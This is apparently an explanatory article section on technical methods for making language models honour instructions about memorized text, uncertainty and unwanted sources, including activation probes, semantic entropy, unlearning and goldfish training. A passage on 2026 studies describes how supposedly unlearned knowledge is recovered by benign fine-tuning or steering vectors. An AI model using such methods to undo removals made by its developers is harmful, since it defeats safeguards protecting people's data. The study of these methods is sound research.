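A list of texts can't identify a memorized passage that is missing from it. Zhang, Shang and Li (2026), in *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, instead use a probe to decide when to alter a model's activations. To build it, they compare the model with a reference model that had less exposure to the texts in question. For each token, they calculate

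signal = log(probability in the model) − log(probability in the reference)

In the sentence "Alice's phone number is 555-0142", both models give the word "is" a high probability, so the signal there is close to zero. Only a model trained on the number gives its digits a high probability, so the signal there is large. In one test, the signal had an AUROC of 0.95 for identifying tokens that training on the text had made more probable. A model's confidence alone had an AUROC of 0.48, no better than chance. This agrees with Banaei and colleagues' result from comparing a model with its twin.

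The researchers need the reference model only to prepare the intervention. From the tokens with a positive signal, they calculate a direction u for detecting memorized text and a direction v for correcting it. While the model runs, its activations h change only when they point far enough along u:

new h = h − β × (u·h) × v, if |u·h| exceeds a threshold

new h = h, otherwise

Here u·h measures how far the activations point along u, and β sets the strength of the correction. The intervention uses a trace inside the model, but the researchers built the readout themselves, so the model need not understand an instruction or report anything.

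On Pythia-6.9B, this reduced the share of test sequences that the model completed word for word from 89% to 7%. But the probe also made the model substantially worse at predicting other text, which should have been unaffected. Perplexity on that text rose from 19.5 to 29.2, so the typical probability the model gave to the correct next token fell by a third. In tests on small language models, applying the correction to every token raised perplexity by a further 2.4 to 4.1 points.

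The correction was also weak on the most thoroughly memorized material. Qwen2.5-7B reproduced 77% of personal records that appeared three times in its training data, and the correction reduced this to 1%. For records that appeared eight times, the correction reduced the rate only from 100% to 84%. Requiring two strong probe responses in a row, to protect ordinary text, eliminated that improvement.

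### Asking the same question several times

No developer has a list of all the errors a model will make, so "flag when unsure" needs a different detector. *Semantic entropy*, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, measures how much a model's answers to the same question disagree in meaning. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024) explains a *Nature* paper in which the Oxford research group OATML built on the method.

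*Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression* (2025) sets out the calculation. A program samples several answers, and a second model groups those that mean the same, such as "It's Paris" and "Paris, I think". The program adds up the probability of the answers in each group and calculates

semantic entropy = −Σ p(group) × log p(group)

Suppose ten answers about a bishop's death give 1342 four times, 1347 three times and 1351 three times. If the program uses these shares as the probabilities, the entropy is 1.09. If all ten answers give 1342, even in different words, the entropy is zero. For longer texts, *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) applies the method to one claim at a time. It sorts 25 new answers by whether they support the claim, contradict it or do neither.

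Grouping answers by meaning handles differences in wording, so "10 cents" and "$0.10" count as one answer. A request to name a chemical element still gets a high score, because the correct answers differ in meaning.

Consistent errors are a more serious problem. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) sampled ten answers per question from Llama 3 8B and found that about 12% of its hallucinations were identical in all ten. Their entropy is zero, the lowest possible score, so a threshold low enough to flag them would flag every answer. Sebastian Farquhar, one of the method's developers, told the University of Oxford (2024) that it won't catch consistent mistakes.

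Results for the remaining errors vary. *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) describes detection as strong across tasks, but *BEACON* (2026) measured an AUROC of only 0.595 for semantic entropy on its own benchmark. Adding 30 other signals raised this to 0.825 in the best run. *BEACON* proposes the combined method, so its benchmark may not be a neutral test, but the difference suggests that disagreement between answers leaves out a lot of usable information.

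Sampling ten answers also takes roughly ten times as much compute as sampling one. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes probes that estimate semantic entropy with less compute. The diversity-oriented method trains the model to vary its answers more when it is uncertain. Neither method helps if every training text gave the same wrong date.

### Training a model to forget

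A developer can try to remove memorized text or unwanted beliefs instead of detecting them. *Position* (2026) defines unlearning as changing a model so that it behaves approximately like one trained from scratch without the data to be removed. Retraining a large model for every request would be too expensive, so developers usually train the finished model further.

The simplest method, *gradient ascent*, reverses ordinary training and lowers the probability of each text to be forgotten. *Negative preference optimization* does this relative to the original model. If π(x) is the current probability of text x and π₀(x) is its original probability, the two methods minimize these losses, apart from constant factors:

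gradient ascent: loss = log π(x)

negative preference optimization: loss = −log σ(−β × log[π(x) ÷ π₀(x)])

The second, negative preference optimization, is the ParaPO loss without the preferred paraphrase. The difference matters because the logarithm of a probability has no lower limit. Gradient ascent pushes log π(x) down with the same force however improbable the text already is, and can damage everything else the model does. *LLM Ghostbusters* (2026) calls this *catastrophic collapse*. In negative preference optimization, the push weakens as log π(x) falls. With β at 0.1, it drops to about 1% of its initial strength once log π(x) has fallen by 50.

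*ParaPO* tested both methods on Llama 3.1 8B, using a collection of books as the texts to forget. The scores measure the same things as in the previous section.

| Training | Web copying | Book copying | Copying in creative writing | Quotation on request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.4 | 15.6 | 17.3 | 26.5 |
| Gradient ascent on books | 28.2 | 0.4 | 16.9 | 17.0 |
| Negative preference optimization on books | 28.3 | 0.0 | 17.7 | 17.0 |
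| ParaPO | 21.6 | 1.6 | 12.9 | 1.5 |

Unlearning almost eliminated copying from the books, but the test used the same collection that unlearning had targeted. It made little difference in creative writing, where nobody could have listed in advance what the model would copy. It also cut quotation of public-domain texts that users had asked for by a third. ParaPO generalized better to unlisted texts, but it almost stopped the base model from quoting at all.

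Unlearning can remove facts along with wording. In Wei and colleagues' news test, four unlearning methods lowered the model's score on facts from the protected articles by 30 to 58%. By the definition in *Position*, some of that loss may be correct, since a model that had never seen an article might not know its facts. But scores on other news articles fell by 36 to 61%, which is much harder to justify. A company that wants to stop copying without losing facts wants something other than unlearning as *Position* defines it.

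### What belongs on the list?

A developer must turn a request such as "forget this song" into a list of texts. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (Jha, Allouah and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard this is. Parts of the lyrics of "Never Gonna Give You Up" appear in at least 147 documents of one training collection. Online, the same words turn up in a code file and a sandwich review. Older training data even contained some of the words of The Weeknd's song "Red Terror" before the song existed, because it quotes a poem from 1910.

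Researchers asked six models to forget 50 songs and books that each model could partly reproduce, then measured how many passages the models could still complete. Lists compiled by searching the training data reduced that number by an average of 20 to 22% for the requested works and 23 to 26% for works that nobody had asked to remove.

The researchers then used the exact test passages as the list, which should be the easiest case. Completions fell by 99.4% for the requested works and by 86.3% for the others, which is mostly an average shift, as defined earlier. A different unlearning method also suppressed most of the other works, so the result doesn't depend on one algorithm. Even a perfect list of target texts therefore isn't enough if the training also affects everything similar.

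This problem is larger when a user wants a model to ignore an encyclopedia, because many other pages repeat the encyclopedia's facts and the model can infer some of them from other facts it retains. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) cites earlier work in which erased facts persisted through logical links and paraphrases. For example, a model made to forget who someone's father was might infer it from facts about a sibling.

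### Removed or hidden?

Several studies from 2026 suggest that unlearning mostly hides knowledge. The most obvious test is to train the model again on the forgotten texts. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) found that models treated with either of the two methods above quickly recovered the knowledge. That alone isn't conclusive, because any model can learn a text it trains on. But a model retrained without the texts resisted recovery better than any of the unlearned models, which is stronger evidence.

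Recovery without retraining on the forgotten texts is stronger evidence. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), fine-tuning on separate, harmless data tended to bring back forgotten content. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) found the same effect in networks trained on logical clauses, even when the new clauses were unrelated to the erased one. The later training moved the weights largely back along the path the erasure had taken.

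*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) recovered forgotten knowledge without further training. The researchers estimated a steering vector from English data about authors the model was meant to remember, so the vector did not contain the forgotten facts. Adding it to the model's activations brought back some of those facts in English and other languages, especially Chinese. They chose the steering strength that recovered the most, so the result shows what a determined attacker could get rather than what an ordinary user would see.

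Image classifiers show a similar pattern. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, tested 12 unlearning methods and restored much of the supposedly deleted information after most of them.

If the goal is only to stop a model from printing a book during normal use, it may be acceptable for the model to still know the text. Russinovich and Salem (2025) aim only for this in *Obliviate*. Their method trains a model to avoid its most likely token at regular intervals in each listed text, here after every five tokens, and to keep its other predictions unchanged. On excerpts from ten well-known books, the longest match fell to between 2 and 5 words, while scores on general tests stayed within 1% of their original values. The overlap in pairs of words also fell to a negligible level, which shows that the new text diverged from the original. The short matches alone would not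 show this, because a close copy with every sixth word changed would also have no match longer than five words.

To follow "ignore source X", a model must do more than stop stating what it learned from X. A belief it no longer states can still shape its answers, as in the forecasts that seemed free of later knowledge but relied on it.

### Preventing storage in the first place

A developer who has not yet trained the model can avoid much of this. *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!* (Hans, Wen and colleagues, 2024) describes leaving a fraction of the tokens, such as one in four, out of the loss. The model still reads these tokens as context but never learns to predict them, so it has to guess when it reaches one.

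Small gaps in memorization greatly reduce a model's chance of reproducing a long passage. A model that predicts each memorized token with a probability of 0.999 reproduces 256 tokens in a row 77% of the time. If it has to guess every third token, and each guess has a 95% chance of being right, that falls to 1%.

The gaps must be in the same places in every copy of a passage. If they were random, the model would eventually learn the tokens missing from one copy by training on another. Hans and colleagues therefore use the 13 preceding tokens to determine whether the model skips the next one. This protects exact repeats, but a near-duplicate with slightly different words can have different gaps, so the model can learn the missing tokens from it.

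In an extreme test, Hans and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on the same 100 Wikipedia articles 100 times. The model memorized 84 of them with standard training and none with goldfish training. In a more normal training run, a model with 1.1 billion parameters saw 2,000 documents 50 times each. When goldfish training left out one token in three or four, the model reproduced the documents about as poorly as a model that had never seen them. Hans and colleagues don't claim these results are guarantees, and they did not test much larger models.

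The method needs no list of protected texts, since it can apply to the whole training set. Its main drawback is extra training. If a quarter of the tokens are left out, a model has to process 26.7 billion tokens to learn from 20 billion.

After goldfish training, the model no longer reproduced the repeated documents at length, which is probably what a company wants when it writes "do not repeat your training data". An outsider could still often tell that the documents were in the training data. A test that compares a text's loss with how far a computer can compress it detected well over 60% of them, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

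Knowledge from after a given date is easier to exclude during training than to suppress later. A model trained only on text from before 2018, like the date-limited DatedGPT models, would expect the Tokyo Olympics in 2020 without working out what to ignore. Such a model meets the definition in *Position* by construction, provided that its training texts are dated correctly and contain no later edits. The developer needs a separate model for each cutoff, and an early cutoff leaves less text to learn from. Leaving out an encyclopedia works the same way, but the developer would also have to remove other pages that copied its errors.

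### Rewriting the instruction

Users and most companies can't retrain a model or filter its tokens, but they can change what they ask for. Some published prompts already rely on triggers the model can perceive, such as the rule against book passages in Anthropic's Fable 5.1 prompt. *Anthropic Updates Claude System Prompts to Strictly Block Copyrighted Lyrics and Text*, a summary of an analysis by the programmer Simon Willison, describes a ban on copyrighted lyrics, poems and book passages that holds even if the user claims to have written the text. The prompt allows works first published before 1929 and tells Claude to rely on its own knowledge of publication dates. Claude can therefore perceive most of the trigger, though a wrong date would still lead to the wrong decision.

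Published prompts are incomplete. Willison reports that Claude's guidelines for web search and citation are in separate blocks outside the published text. He learned this by asking Claude, which is a reasonable source here because its prompt contains those blocks.

"Do not repeat your training data" could be rewritten as "Do not give more than 15 words in a row from a song, poem, book or article that the user names or pastes in." A model can recognize such a request and count the words. Without exceptions, the rule will wrongly block users who want help with their own poem or a page of *Moby Dick*. It also misses passages that the model reproduces without being asked, so those need an output filter.

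*Disabled "Suggestions Matching Public Code"*, a guide for companies that block Copilot suggestions that match public code, gives similar advice. Its example is a pom.xml file, a standard settings file for Java projects. The guide lists "Generate a pom.xml for this workspace without using public code" as a bad prompt and recommends asking for the file without its most standard sections, then adding those separately. This replaces a condition about where code comes from with one about what to write, though the guide doesn't test the approach in an experiment.

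"Flag when unsure" could be replaced with "Write 'not checked' after every citation, date or figure that you did not look up in this conversation." The record of searches is in the prompt, and a program can check the flags against it. How well the flags work depends on how much more reliable the looked-up facts are than the rest. Suppose an answer contains 100 citations, with 3 errors among the 60 that were looked up and 12 among the 40 from memory. The rule flags 80% of the wrong citations and 33% of the right ones. That 47-point difference is more than twice the difference that the confidence ratings in Kumaran's tests could support. If 9 of the looked-up citations and 6 of the others were wrong, the rule would flag 40% of both wrong and right citations and be useless.

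The rule will also flag many facts that the model reliably gets right, such as the boiling point of water, and fail to flag a wrong date that the model copied from a web page. Users may stop reading the warnings if most of them are about correct answers.

"Ignore what you learned from source X" could become "Answer only from the documents below, quote the passage that supports each claim, and say so if they do not contain the answer." Microsoft offers a tool that checks whether the supplied documents support a model's claims. But X can still influence claims that the documents support, for example by shaping which facts the model mentions. The documents may also repeat X's errors. Wei and colleagues found another risk, that a model can copy long passages from documents in its prompt. A short limit on quotations would reduce that risk, and MemFree could enforce it because the documents provide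 the list it needs.

Models sometimes disobey instructions even when they can perceive the trigger, so even a perfect substitute for a hidden trigger doesn't guarantee compliance. The table lists the closest practical substitutes for the main hidden triggers.

| Hidden trigger | Visible stand-in | Outside detector | Remaining failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text was in the training data | A long quotation from a work that the user names or supplies | Filter that compares output with a list of texts | Close paraphrases and unlisted texts |
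| The model is unsure | A citation, date or figure that the model did not look up | Semantic entropy, or a check of each citation | Consistent errors and errors in the sources |
| A belief came from source X | A claim without support in the supplied documents | Program that compares claims with the documents | X's errors in other sources, and its influence on what the model selects |
| A belief concerns events after a date | A stated fact with a later date | Comparison with a model trained only on earlier text | Wrongly dated texts and influence that the answer does not state |
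| A name or hint changed the answer | The presence of a name or hint, which the user can remove beforehand | Comparison of answers with and without it | Other details that give away the same information |
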